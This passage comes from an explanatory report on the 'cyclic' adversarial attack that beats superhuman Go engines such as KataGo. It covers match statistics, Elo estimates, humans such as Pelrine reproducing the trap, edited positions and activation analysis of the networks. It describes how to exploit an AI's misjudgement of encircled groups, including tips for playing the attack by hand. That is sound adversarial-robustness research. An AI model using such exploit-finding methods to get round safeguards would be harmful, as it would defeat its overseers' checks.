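| 4,096 | Forbidden | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Allowed | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Allowed | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Allowed | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so their 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 69 to 91 per cent and 58 to 84 per cent. The drop between one million and ten million visits could be chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large for that. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team ran the largest searches on many parallel threads, with 1,024 at ten million visits. Parallel threads make a search of a given size somewhat weaker, so the last row may understate how much ten million visits can help.

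Scoring rules cannot explain these wins. Games against the restricted victim normally continue until every point belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory, which leaves no disputed dead stones. Wang and colleagues also checked that the cyclic adversary was not winning through early passes. Pelrine examined games against restricted victims, and in every one the adversary won through a capture that the victim had misjudged.

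Against a victim with 8,192 visits, the adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the same sizes on which it built its rings. General skill or a quirk of the match software would not obviously explain why its wins were limited to those sizes. The same adversary also lost to a novice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, in two games recorded on the project's page *Human games*.

The adversary wins while searching less than KataGo, using 600 visits to the victim's 4,096. Giving it more visits did not help. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600.

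The win rates only indirectly measure how often KataGo misjudges a ring. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let the victim save the ring. The adversary's search models a victim that does not search, so it sometimes predicts that the victim will leave the ring undefended and delays the capture. In the other six, the victim broke out, but with moves that would also have been natural for finishing a game it was winning easily.

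The same weakness lowers the adversary's win rate against heavy search. The adversary won 41 of 50 games against a victim with one million visits, and in five of the nine it lost, it had a certain win at some point. It therefore reached a winning position in 46 of the 50 games. When the team gave it a more accurate model of the victim in those five positions, it found the right move in each.

A network can also resist the attack without judging rings any better. As the adversary specialised, it won less often against the early 6-block network from the start of its curriculum. Pelrine's explanation is that this weak network plays many needless defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happen to save the threatened group.

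### Where superhuman strength begins

Whether these are defeats of a superhuman engine depends on how strong KataGo is at each level of search. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through a chain of Elo ratings. A player d points ahead is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, or about 91 per cent with a 400-point lead.

| Player | Basis for the estimate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
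| Top human in 2022 | Results against other professionals | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | Won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals; the team assumes it would win at least 90% against the top human | 4,245 |
| Final ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | About 150 points above the prototype | 4,395 |
| KataGo's best 2019 network, 80,000 visits | At least equal to the final ELF OpenGo | 4,395 |
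| The same network, 1,600 visits | About 834 points lower, by extrapolation | 3,561 |
| The victim, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the player above | 2,738 |
| The victim, 8 visits | 325 points above no search | 3,063 |
| The victim, 512 visits | 1,762 points above no search | 4,500 |

If KataGo gains the same number of rating points each time its visits double between 8 and 512, its rating is about 3,780 at 64 visits and 4,020 at 128. It therefore overtakes the top human between 64 and 128 visits, which fits the team's conclusion that it is superhuman beyond 128. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* implies a rating of about 5,120 for the same network at 4,096 visits.

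The weakest step is the assumption about ELF OpenGo. Winning 20 games out of 20 is consistent with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, and a rate that low would reduce every later estimate by about 120 points. KataGo would then be only slightly above the top human at 128 visits, but still more than 1,100 points ahead at 4,096.

The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A should beat C. The cyclic adversary is an exception, because it beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. The assumption is safer within the chain, since no player in it had trained specifically to exploit another. The estimate therefore describes KataGo's strength against opponents who play ordinary Go, and the matches show that this strength gives little protection against the cyclic adversary.

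### The victim's forecasts

For most of a typical lost game, the victim estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. This estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this over many games by calculating the victim's prediction error at each stage as −ln p, where p is the probability the victim gave to the actual result. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.69 whoever wins. A player who predicts a win with 99 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. In games that the adversary won, the error of a victim with 4,096 visits stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves from the end, when it fell close to its usual level in self-play. This is consistent with the victim's forecast collapsing one move before the capture, because play often continues long after the ring is captured.

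In one of these games, the forecast changed direction several times:

| Move | Victim's forecast of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Under 1% |
| 254 | Over 99% |
| 266 | Under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Under 1% |
| 273 | The adversary captures the ring |

A ko fight was going on at the time. In a ko fight, a player who may not recapture immediately first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. These exchanges plausibly pushed the capture beyond the reach of the search and back again several times, so that the forecast was right when the search reached the capture and the value head's error returned when it didn't. After the capture, the forecast stayed below 1 per cent until the end of the game.

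The adversary's forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident. Its network is convolutional, like KataGo's, so that design alone does not prevent better forecasts of these games. As with the pass attack, though, the adversary had trained on games against KataGo and may have learned only that such positions tend to end well for it. Pelrine's analysis of its missed captures does not rule out that the adversary also misjudges some rings.

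The victim engine predicts a win until the capture is close. This is evidence against goal failure, at least the form in which the engine evaluates the position correctly but plays for something other than a win.

### Why more search helps only partly

Search corrects the value head's errors only where it reaches the end of the game or positions that the value head evaluates more accurately. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on training chess engines, gives an example on a scale where 0 is an even game and −1 a certain loss. A network rates one position at 0.004, although its true value is about −0.82. One move later, the network's rating is −0.34, so a search that looks one move further can correct much of the error. With a ring, the value head may be wrong at every step until just before the capture, so looking one move further often adds another wrong value to the average.

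The policy head makes the problem worse. When the value head rates all the moves in a position about equally, the search formula divides the playouts roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the adversary needs two more quiet moves before the danger becomes visible, and that the victim plays elsewhere between them. If the policy head gives each quiet move 1 per cent and the victim's reply 50 per cent, the line receives 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005 of the playouts, or one in 20,000. If the danger is one more exchange away, the share falls by another factor of 200, to one in four million. A victim with 4,096 visits would probably miss both lines. With ten million, it would reach the longer one two or three times, and would need more playouts for the bad result to outweigh the good ones.

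Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search on fixed positions. An adversary may win less often against a victim that searches more even if the victim's judgment is no better, because more search also makes the adversary's model of the victim less accurate and may lead the victim to build fewer rings. Pelrine therefore took ten games the victim had lost and selected the last position in each that the victim could still have won. The team then ran KataGo on these positions with increasing amounts of search. The victim had used 1,600 visits in the original games.

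| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search improves KataGo's judgment, but it takes many visits. Six further positions came from games in which the decisive mistake was only three moves before the capture. KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits and five with 500,000. The sixth took between one million and 2.5 million visits.

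These sixteen positions came from an older version of the adversary, trained against victims with no more than 256 visits. The final version, trained against much heavier search, sets traps that take more moves to play out. In samples of 25 wins each, the average distance from the victim's decisive mistake to the capture was 6.4 moves for the older version against 1,600 visits and 8.4 for the final version against ten million visits. The difference is statistically significant, and none of the final version's traps was shorter than five moves. More search protects KataGo against a given trap, but an adversary that trains against more search learns to set longer ones.

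The team also took five positions from games that a victim with one million visits had lost to the final adversary. Given a billion visits to find a winning move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical remedy.

The matches show that the error is in the network's evaluation, but they can't show what causes it. Every lost game combines a ring with dead stones inside it, a long encirclement and a large lead for the victim, and any of these might contribute to the error.

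## Evidence from human players and other engines

In the controlled matches, a specially trained program played the same network it had learned to beat. Games between other opponents help show how specific the weakness is. Novices have beaten these adversarial programs, and stronger players have copied the cyclic attack and beaten the engines.

### Novices against the adversaries

The novice who beat both adversaries was Tony Wang, first author on the paper about the attacks. *Human games* records two wins over each. He beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board, and the cyclic adversary by much smaller margins.

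The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a novice beats the adversary, a pattern Wang and colleagues call non-transitivity. Elo ratings cannot represent this because they give each player a single number. KataGo with 4,096 visits has a rating of about 5,120, so an adversary that wins 97.3 per cent of games against it should have a rating of about 5,740. At that rating, it would lose to the top human about once in 50,000 games and almost never lose to a novice.

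The team looked for this pattern, in which the adversaries beat KataGo but lose to novices, because beating KataGo would not by itself have revealed a weakness. A more efficient training method might have produced a better Go player with much less compute, but that program would also beat people. Since novices beat the adversaries, the adversaries must be exploiting a particular weakness in how KataGo plays.

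The triangle is weaker evidence about what KataGo gets wrong, because a capability gap, a misgeneralized evaluation and even a goal failure could all produce it. Tony Wang may have won without having to judge a ring, so his win doesn't show that novices understand rings better than KataGo does. An early, weak KataGo network also resists the cyclic adversary, apparently because its needless defensive moves happen to save its groups.

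The adversary also played Tony Wang at a disadvantage, because its search predicted his replies as if he were KataGo with one visit. The team expects that it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it does badly against some other versions of KataGo. Novice play also beat the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS, where the team let the public play it for a month, while bots there lost to its attack. The poor predictions may explain part of Tony Wang's margin, but a strong general player could beat a novice without a model of how the novice plays.

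### People using the cyclic attack

Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about 6 dan amateur, roughly the level of an international master in chess.

The explainer also gives advice for copying the attack. The outer encirclement can be loose, as long as the engine's stones can't break out. The player should then start filling the liberties of those stones, even if an ordinary count suggests the capturing race is lost.

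Pelrine's published results are as follows:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Standard conditions for human players | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with nine handicap stones | Won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

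JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. With only 15 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate is wide, from about 68 to almost 100 per cent. But the trap worked in all 15 games. Even in his one loss, Pelrine captured the ring, and the bot won only because it had enough points elsewhere.

In a handicap game, one player starts with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. The cyclic attack can overcome such a lead because a single large capture is worth more than the lead.

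At 100,000 visits, Pelrine beat a version of KataGo with a newer network, which Wu had trained for a tournament and the team expected to be at least as strong as the original victim. The attack therefore works against more than one set of weights. Human players are also unlikely to be winning by repeating an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse the network, because the engine's replies differ from game to game.

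Pelrine's success is some evidence about the kind of error KataGo makes. The adversary trained on about a million games and could query KataGo's policy head throughout, whereas Pelrine had only game records to study. A person could hardly have learned to cause KataGo's mistakes near rings so reliably if they had no common pattern. A single faulty rule or missing concept would explain this well, but a large collection of unrelated errors would not, although KataGo may have those too. People can copy only exploits they can describe to themselves, and the author who tried to copy the pass attack by hand failed under the paper's settings.

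### Whether other engines share the fault

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman engines without training it further. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, an open-source engine built on DeepMind's published methods, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting replies that these engines did not make.

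A commenter on the LessWrong explainer took these low rates to mean that only KataGo had the problem. Tony Wang replied that even 3.5 per cent is far too high for so weak a player. Someone who won that share of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated roughly 3,250, enough for the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are stronger than any human, so the adversary's results against them imply a rating at least as high as a top professional's, yet it loses to Wang. The commenter withdrew the objection.

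The argument does not depend on the exact ratings. Even a gap of 2,000 Elo points, probably less than the distance between a novice and these engines, gives the weaker player one win in 100,000 games. Tony Wang added that the adversary won through the cyclic attack, so the engines are unlikely to have lost for unrelated reasons.

Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games. This suggests that the adversary's low win rate is due more to its own inflexibility than to Leela Zero's resistance to the trap. With only nine games, Pelrine's true win rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent, but even 30 per cent is well above the adversary's rate. A person who understands the trap can adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent, while the adversary keeps choosing moves that anticipate KataGo's replies.

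The evidence for several other engines consists of test positions, in which someone sets up a ring on the board and checks how the engine rates it. Wu did this by hand with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, an independent reproduction of AlphaZero, and found that the policy and value heads of all three badly misjudged the rings. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows the same error in Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese engines. At first Tony Wang could cite only this video for FineArt, but the published paper lists FineArt among the engines that people have beaten with the cyclic attack.

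| Engine | Lost full games to the cyclic attack | Misjudged rings in test positions |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | To the adversary and to people | Yes |
| Leela Zero | To the adversary and to people | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | To the adversary and to people | Yes |
| FineArt | To people | Yes |
| Sai | To people | No test reported |
| Golaxy | None reported | Yes |
| MiniGo | None reported | Yes |

A misjudged test position does not prove that anyone could win a game this way, because the engine might never build the ring. Wu points out that engines have different styles, some of which may happen to make the trap harder to set, but he thinks this matters less than the fact that the adversary trained only against KataGo. Test positions are still the more direct evidence of why engines lose, because they show the misjudgment regardless of the attacker's skill.

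The shared error rules out some explanations specific to KataGo. The error does not require global pooling or the ownership target, because Wu added both to the AlphaZero design and the reproductions of AlphaZero misjudge rings without them. A fault in the team's match software cannot explain the error either.

It is harder to say which shared feature of the engines causes the error. Tony Wang mentions two earlier weaknesses that were widespread among Go engines. One was the ladder, a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group as it flees diagonally across the board. The other was a complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers added specific countermeasures for both. Wang suggests that similar networks trained in similar ways learn similar shortcuts, and so make the same mistakes. But these engines all combine convolutional networks with self-play,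 so comparing them cannot separate the effects of network design and training games. When Wu commented in 2023, he knew of nobody who had tried a transformer, the design behind most language models, in Go, but later experiments have used one.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the error is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a misgeneralized evaluation or a capability gap. The engines would all overrate rings if they had learned the same faulty way of counting liberties, but they might also do so if each had encountered too few endangered rings to learn anything useful about them.

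### Ke Jie's advice and Shin Jin-seo's match

Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that the way to beat the best engines is to "play dumb", with moves that look foolish. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a summary of the stream by the Chinese media account 三言财经, reports that he traced the method to people who set very weak AIs against strong ones and then found that humans could do the same. He said it works even when the engine receives nine handicap stones.

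This closely matches the history of the cyclic attack, so Ke is probably describing it, although he doesn't mention rings. He says the human plays messy moves and the engine follows along until it is worn down, but this leaves out the trap. When Wang and colleagues tested simple hand-written opponents against KataGo with early passing forbidden, none did well, so messy play is not enough without the trap.

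The account includes no games, engine versions or win rates. Ke's remarks are therefore better evidence that a leading professional believes the weakness is real than that current engines still have it to the same degree.

He also claims that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known the trick in 2017. This is a guess, which players cannot test because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. It is reasonable in that engines built on AlphaGo's successors misjudge rings, but knowing about the weakness does not guarantee a win. Leela Zero won three of its nine games against Pelrine, who had studied the attack closely.

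Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July, with a two-stone handicap in each game, was a different kind of achievement. KataGo had much less time than Shin and could not calculate during his turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the first game.

Shin lost that game. KataGo's early moves upset his preparation, and after a slight mistake at move 90 he had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre. He failed, and KataGo later captured one of his groups. According to the newspaper, rescuing isolated groups is what AI does best. If so, KataGo's errors about rings do not come from a general inability to judge whether a group is in danger.

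Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose the Flying Dagger opening because its long sequence settles much of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. This explanation doesn't involve the old weakness, although the opening might look like an attempt to exploit it. In the third game, which he won by 11.5 points, Shin avoided fighting and concentrated on territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

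None of these accounts describes a captured ring, and Shin's approach was nearly the opposite of the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gives the engine territory and then starts a long fight inside it. The scores also fit ordinary play, with Shin playing well enough to keep part of his head start. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 or 18 points, and KataGo made up roughly 13 points in one of its two losses and 7 in the other.

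The two handicaps show how much the exploit matters. The world's best player, apparently without using it, won two games out of three with a two-stone head start, while a strong amateur who used it could give a KataGo bot nine stones and win. The differences in version and hardware are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Some headlines blurred the distinction. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so without a handicap more than three years earlier. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game and notes that he received a two-stone handicap.

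The report on Shin's second game also suggests why professionals might have missed the weakness for so long. When an engine leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are almost certain that it has an answer, so they tend to avoid the fight. That is usually wise, but players who always assume the engine has an answer will never discover that KataGo sometimes ignores a ring because it has misjudged the danger.

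### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

The LessWrong explainer originally described Go as "unsolved", which started an argument about what the human wins prove. Commenters objected that a "solved" game is one for which the result of perfect play is known, which was never true of Go. The author then retitled the post to claim that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs. One commenter had also called the original framing misleading because humans had merely carried out an exploit discovered through a KataGo-style training run that used considerable computing power.

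The explainer's author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. If a computer found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings and a human won with it, the human would still have beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that the credit would be less clear if the computer had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The commenter's version is the better analogy, because the adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network throughout its own training.

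The author replied that a player who gets no help during the game has to remember something short and general enough to apply to new positions, which is what players usually mean by a tactic or strategy. The author conceded that if two particular opening moves made Carlsen play at random, using them would not really count as beating him. The cyclic attack is more complicated than that, because a player still has to build the ring, contain it and manage the capturing race.

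The objection is right about who discovered the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. This affects how much credit people deserve, but in a given position KataGo misjudges the ring in the same way whether a person or a program first found the trap.

The author also doubted that a generally weak player could exploit a flaw in Carlsen's play the way the adversary exploits KataGo. Even if a computer found such a pattern, probably only another top grandmaster could use it. Human champions have weaknesses too, but KataGo's is unusually large, since an amateur can use it to overcome a nine-stone handicap.

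KataGo is still superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, as Shin's two-stone handicap illustrates. The word is wrong if it means that no human can beat KataGo on even terms, because Pelrine beat it repeatedly.

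## Evidence from edited positions and network activations

Researchers cannot tell from the lost games alone whether KataGo's misjudgment comes from the ring itself, the dead stones inside it, the wall around it or the victim's large lead. They can test each possibility by editing a position to change one feature, leaving the others alone and running the network on both versions. They can also record the network's activations on the two boards and look for where they diverge.

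### Breaking the ring

Across many positions from the attack, Wu found that KataGo's error disappears when he edits the board to break the ring, even when the inner stones stay surrounded. He breaks the ring with a crosscut, a two-by-two square in which each colour holds two opposite corners. Neither colour connects through a crosscut, so the ring is broken there but the stones inside still cannot get out.

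Wu posted three diagrams to illustrate this. In one, the surrounding group links back to itself, and KataGo consistently misjudges such positions. In the other two, the surrounding group encloses the inner stones without meeting itself, and KataGo judges the positions correctly. The result was the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay on the outside or between it and the inner stones.

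Wu was answering *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which doubts that a faulty way of counting liberties on rings fully explains the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on its inner side. Wu replied that this success supports his view, because if KataGo copes with interior liberties until the group closes into a ring, the ring must be what matters. That is a good argument about what triggers the error, but it doesn't show that the faulty rule counts liberties, since any rule that fails on closed loops would produce the same pattern.

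Wu did not say how many positions he edited or how far the forecasts moved. Wang and colleagues later published a few carefully matched pairs. In one hand-built pair, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones opens or closes the ring. The swap does not change the score, the best next moves, the status of any group or the number of liberties of any stone, so a network that counted liberties correctly would get the same counts on both boards. Many versions of KataGo's network nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

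These results count against goal failure, because an engine that judged both boards correctly but pursued another aim would give similar forecasts for them. They also count against a general inability to handle surrounded groups or dead stones, since that would persist after the ring was opened. They do not show whether the engine has learned a rule that fails on rings or has no usable knowledge of them, because opening the ring makes the position more like those in self-play, and either fault would then disappear.

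KataGo also misjudges some constructed positions that don't involve rings. In one by Wang and colleagues, Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can always win by a simple method. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black joins them, and otherwise Black joins any two unconnected columns. Once connected, the columns surround a large white group, which Black can capture. Playing Black from this position against a copy of itself, KataGo loses 40 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is the length of the plan, since one missed reply loses the game.

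They also cite a 2022 study by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to a board. The additions barely changed KataGo's forecast at 800 visits, so a moderate search was enough to avoid the error. Wang and colleagues object that such boards are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a poor move. Rings are therefore one of several sources of error, and they stand out because the error persists even with a lot of search.

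### How a count could go wrong

The network represents a position as a set of channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Each 3×3 convolution can move information only one point, and Wu compares the process to a game of telephone.

In his hypothesis, the network counts liberties by passing partial totals along a group, with separate channels for totals from the east and from the west. For stones in a line, the count at any one of them would be

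total = own liberties + total from the east + total from the west

Suppose a group's liberties are counted at a stone that has none of its own, and the group's only four liberties lie some distance to the east. If the group is a chain, the count from the west is zero. If its two ends join to form a ring, the same four liberties are also counted from the west, because information about them reaches the stone the other way around the ring.

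| At the counting stone | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 0 | 0 |
| From the east | 4 | 4 |
| From the west | 0 | 4 |
| Network's total | 4 | 8 |
| True total | 4 | 4 |

Another full lap would double the ring's total to 16, and the network is deep enough for this. Each ordinary block contains two 3×3 convolutions, according to Wu's paper on KataGo, so information can travel about 80 points in a 40-block network, or four laps of a 20-stone ring. Four laps is an upper limit, because every layer has its own weights and the network may use only some layers for counting.

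A correct method would need to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a total already covers. Because the layers share no weights, training would have to build this tracking into each one separately. Wu argues that this would use more of the network's capacity and bring almost no benefit in self-play, where large endangered rings are very rare. A small ring is easier because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

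He describes the result as a choice between two concepts. One is the set of distinct liberties:

L(G) = the number of different empty points next to at least one stone of group G

The other is a running sum without memory, which starts from one stone:

R(s) = e(s) + Σ R(n) − a correction for shared points

Here e(s) is the number of empty points next to stone s, and n runs over the neighbouring stones of the same colour, except the one the count just came from. The correction handles a common case in which a single empty point on the inside of a bend touches two stones of the group, so a plain sum would count it twice. Both stones are close to that point, so the network can easily learn to subtract the extra liberty. But on a large ring, the two routes to the same liberty may separate a dozen points away.

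The set is the more elegant concept, but the running sum is simpler to compute. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write a procedure that moves through linked items and forget to mark the ones it has visited, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops.

Wu was over 70 per cent confident only in the broad explanation that convolutions and scarce data together cause the vulnerability. *Adversarial policies in Go* has since reported that a Go engine built on a transformer is also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, which weakens the part about convolutions.

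### Liberties or eyes

Some of the evidence does not fit a literal miscount of liberties. KataGo's code marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network gets the exact number once a ring is down to three. If a wrong number were the only problem, the forecast should improve at that point, but in the lost games it often doesn't collapse until one move before the capture.

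Wang and colleagues show a position in which KataGo misjudges a ring with one stone missing. This is also a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a liberty count passed only between directly connected stones could not cross the gap. The network may treat the two sides as connected, as players often do, because their owner could usually close the gap in time. If so, it is estimating future connections as well as counting liberties.

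Wu doubts that the network literally counts liberties. He explained why in comments under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 analysis of Leela Zero's network. Strong players care about what he calls fighting liberties, roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent cannot safely fill the other without first making a connection, the capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is in the race. Wu thinks a network trained to estimate something this complicated could easily learn a collection of rules of thumb that usually work.

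For this reason he recommends studying eyes instead. His own tests of the engines' outputs suggest that they misjudge eyes on rings in exactly the same way. If a network passes a partial count of eyes round a ring, it could count a single eye twice, once from each direction. This error would have much clearer consequences than a miscount of liberties, because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, whatever surrounds them. A network that counts two eyes should therefore rate the group as almost certainly alive. By contrast, a surrounded group with no eyes will still die, however many liberties it has, if the groups around it all have two eyes.

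A false count of eyes would also explain why the exact liberty marks fail to correct the forecast. A group with two one-point eyes may have only two liberties and still be safe, so if the network had mistakenly counted two eyes, a mark for two liberties would not point to a capture. This makes eyes the more promising version of Wu's hypothesis, although nobody has yet traced a count of eyes or liberties through a network.

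### Differences inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's internals most directly. They ran the network without search and compared its activations, the numbers it computes in its channels between input and output, in two ways.

One comparison used the same ring position as input to nine versions of the 40-block network: the victim from the main experiments, four earlier versions and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on games that started from ring positions. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The newest then began to diverge from the victim, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. The versions without the special training stayed much closer to the victim, so ordinary training over a similar period does not explain the change.

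At layer 26, the victim and the newest version differed mainly in two or three of the 256 channels. The difference was clearest in the channels labelled M4 and K15, where activations changed across the entire board.

The other comparison kept the victim's network fixed and changed the position slightly. The same two channels stood out:

| Position | Edit | Status of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
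|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Exchange the colours of two adjacent stones | Dead | Strong |
| From a human's game against KataGo | Change the colour of one stone | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | Move one stone by one point | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Same game, with the ring already broken | Move the most recent stone | No ring in either version | Nothing unusual |

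The last row is a control, showing that M4 and K15 do not react to every small edit. The difference is fainter for the living ring, which makes sense because that group is safe even without the network's error. A search through thousands of channels will find some that differ between two boards by chance, but the same two are unlikely to differ by chance in several positions and again in the comparison between versions.

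Even so, the study shows only a correlation, because Wang and colleagues did not alter M4 or K15 to test whether KataGo's forecast would change. They note that the versions begin to differ well before layer 26, so these channels may be reacting to an error that arises earlier.

M4 and K15 might even result from the network's overall evaluation. Their numbers change at every point on the board, and the sign of the change depends on whose turn it is. A liberty count for one group would more naturally appear only on that group's stones. A signal for which player is ahead could fill the whole board, because KataGo's global pooling can add the same amount to every point in a channel. The control does not rule this out, since its edit changes neither the ring nor the state of the game. A better control would use a pair of boards with no ring involved, where an ordinary group is alive on one and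 dead on the other. If M4 and K15 changed there too, they would be responding to the evaluation and not the ring.

The depth at which the differences appear is equally ambiguous. At two points per block, a total takes about ten blocks to travel once round a ring of 20 stones, so a counting error could develop before layer 21. But any other judgment that depends on the whole ring would need about as many layers.

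### What a causal test would look like

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports a causal test on a different Go problem, how Leela Zero reads ladders. A ladder is a long diagonal chase that normally ends in a capture, but a stone of the defender's colour in its path, called a ladder breaker, lets the fleeing group escape. The researchers chose Leela Zero because its inputs contain only the stones and whose turn it is, whereas KataGo's code supplies information about ladders.

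They made 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without one, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent on a logarithmic average. With one, the figure was 3.4 per cent. They then ran the network on boards without a breaker, but replaced selected activations with those from the matching boards that had one. This technique is called activation patching. They measured its effect as

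effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the logarithm of the move's probability. An effect of 0 means the replaced activations made no difference, and 100 per cent means they accounted for all of it.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent, which corresponds to reducing the move's probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent, even though no breaker was on the board. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent. Channel 118 therefore carries most of the information that Leela Zero uses to judge these ladders.

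The same technique would work for rings. Researchers could copy M4 and K15 from the board with the open ring into the network's calculation for the closed ring, then see how much of the difference in KataGo's forecast disappears. A large effect would show that the error passes through these channels, but not how it arises. Even for ladders, researchers could not fully explain how channel 118 gets its information. They found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute, but these accounted for only about 40 per cent of the channel's effect.

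Confirming a counting rule would also require varying the number of liberties or eyes on a ring and checking that the internal totals rise accordingly. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, commented under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that getting a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works was probably not hard. But Du had not examined the attack, and a group that had studied a related liberty-counting problem made little progress.

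More recent research of this kind has mostly studied other games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses patching and related methods to find out how chess networks represent future positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how individual parts of a chess network affect its choice of move. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the parts that matter lie deeper in the network at higher skill levels. The paper also notes that strong chess engines can supply the correct answer for any position. Researchers studying rings in Go can't rely on engines in this way, because the strongest Go engines get these positions wrong.

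The closest example of the evidence missing for Go comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) observes that most work on game-playing networks identifies the concepts they represent without explaining the algorithm they use. It describes the algorithm by which a Sokoban network extends a plan across the board. On a very large level, the original network's plans fade after 10 to 15 squares, while a version with adjusted weights gets further. Being able to change a failure this way is strong evidence that an explanation is right.

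KataGo appears in recent research mostly as a measuring tool. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions of who will own each point to map how groups on the board depend on one another, but does not examine how the network produces those predictions. The map could be misleading in any position with a ring of stones in danger of capture.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

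*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats KataGo's error as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Liberties seem an ideal example of a concept every learner should find, because the rules define them exactly and every capture depends on them.

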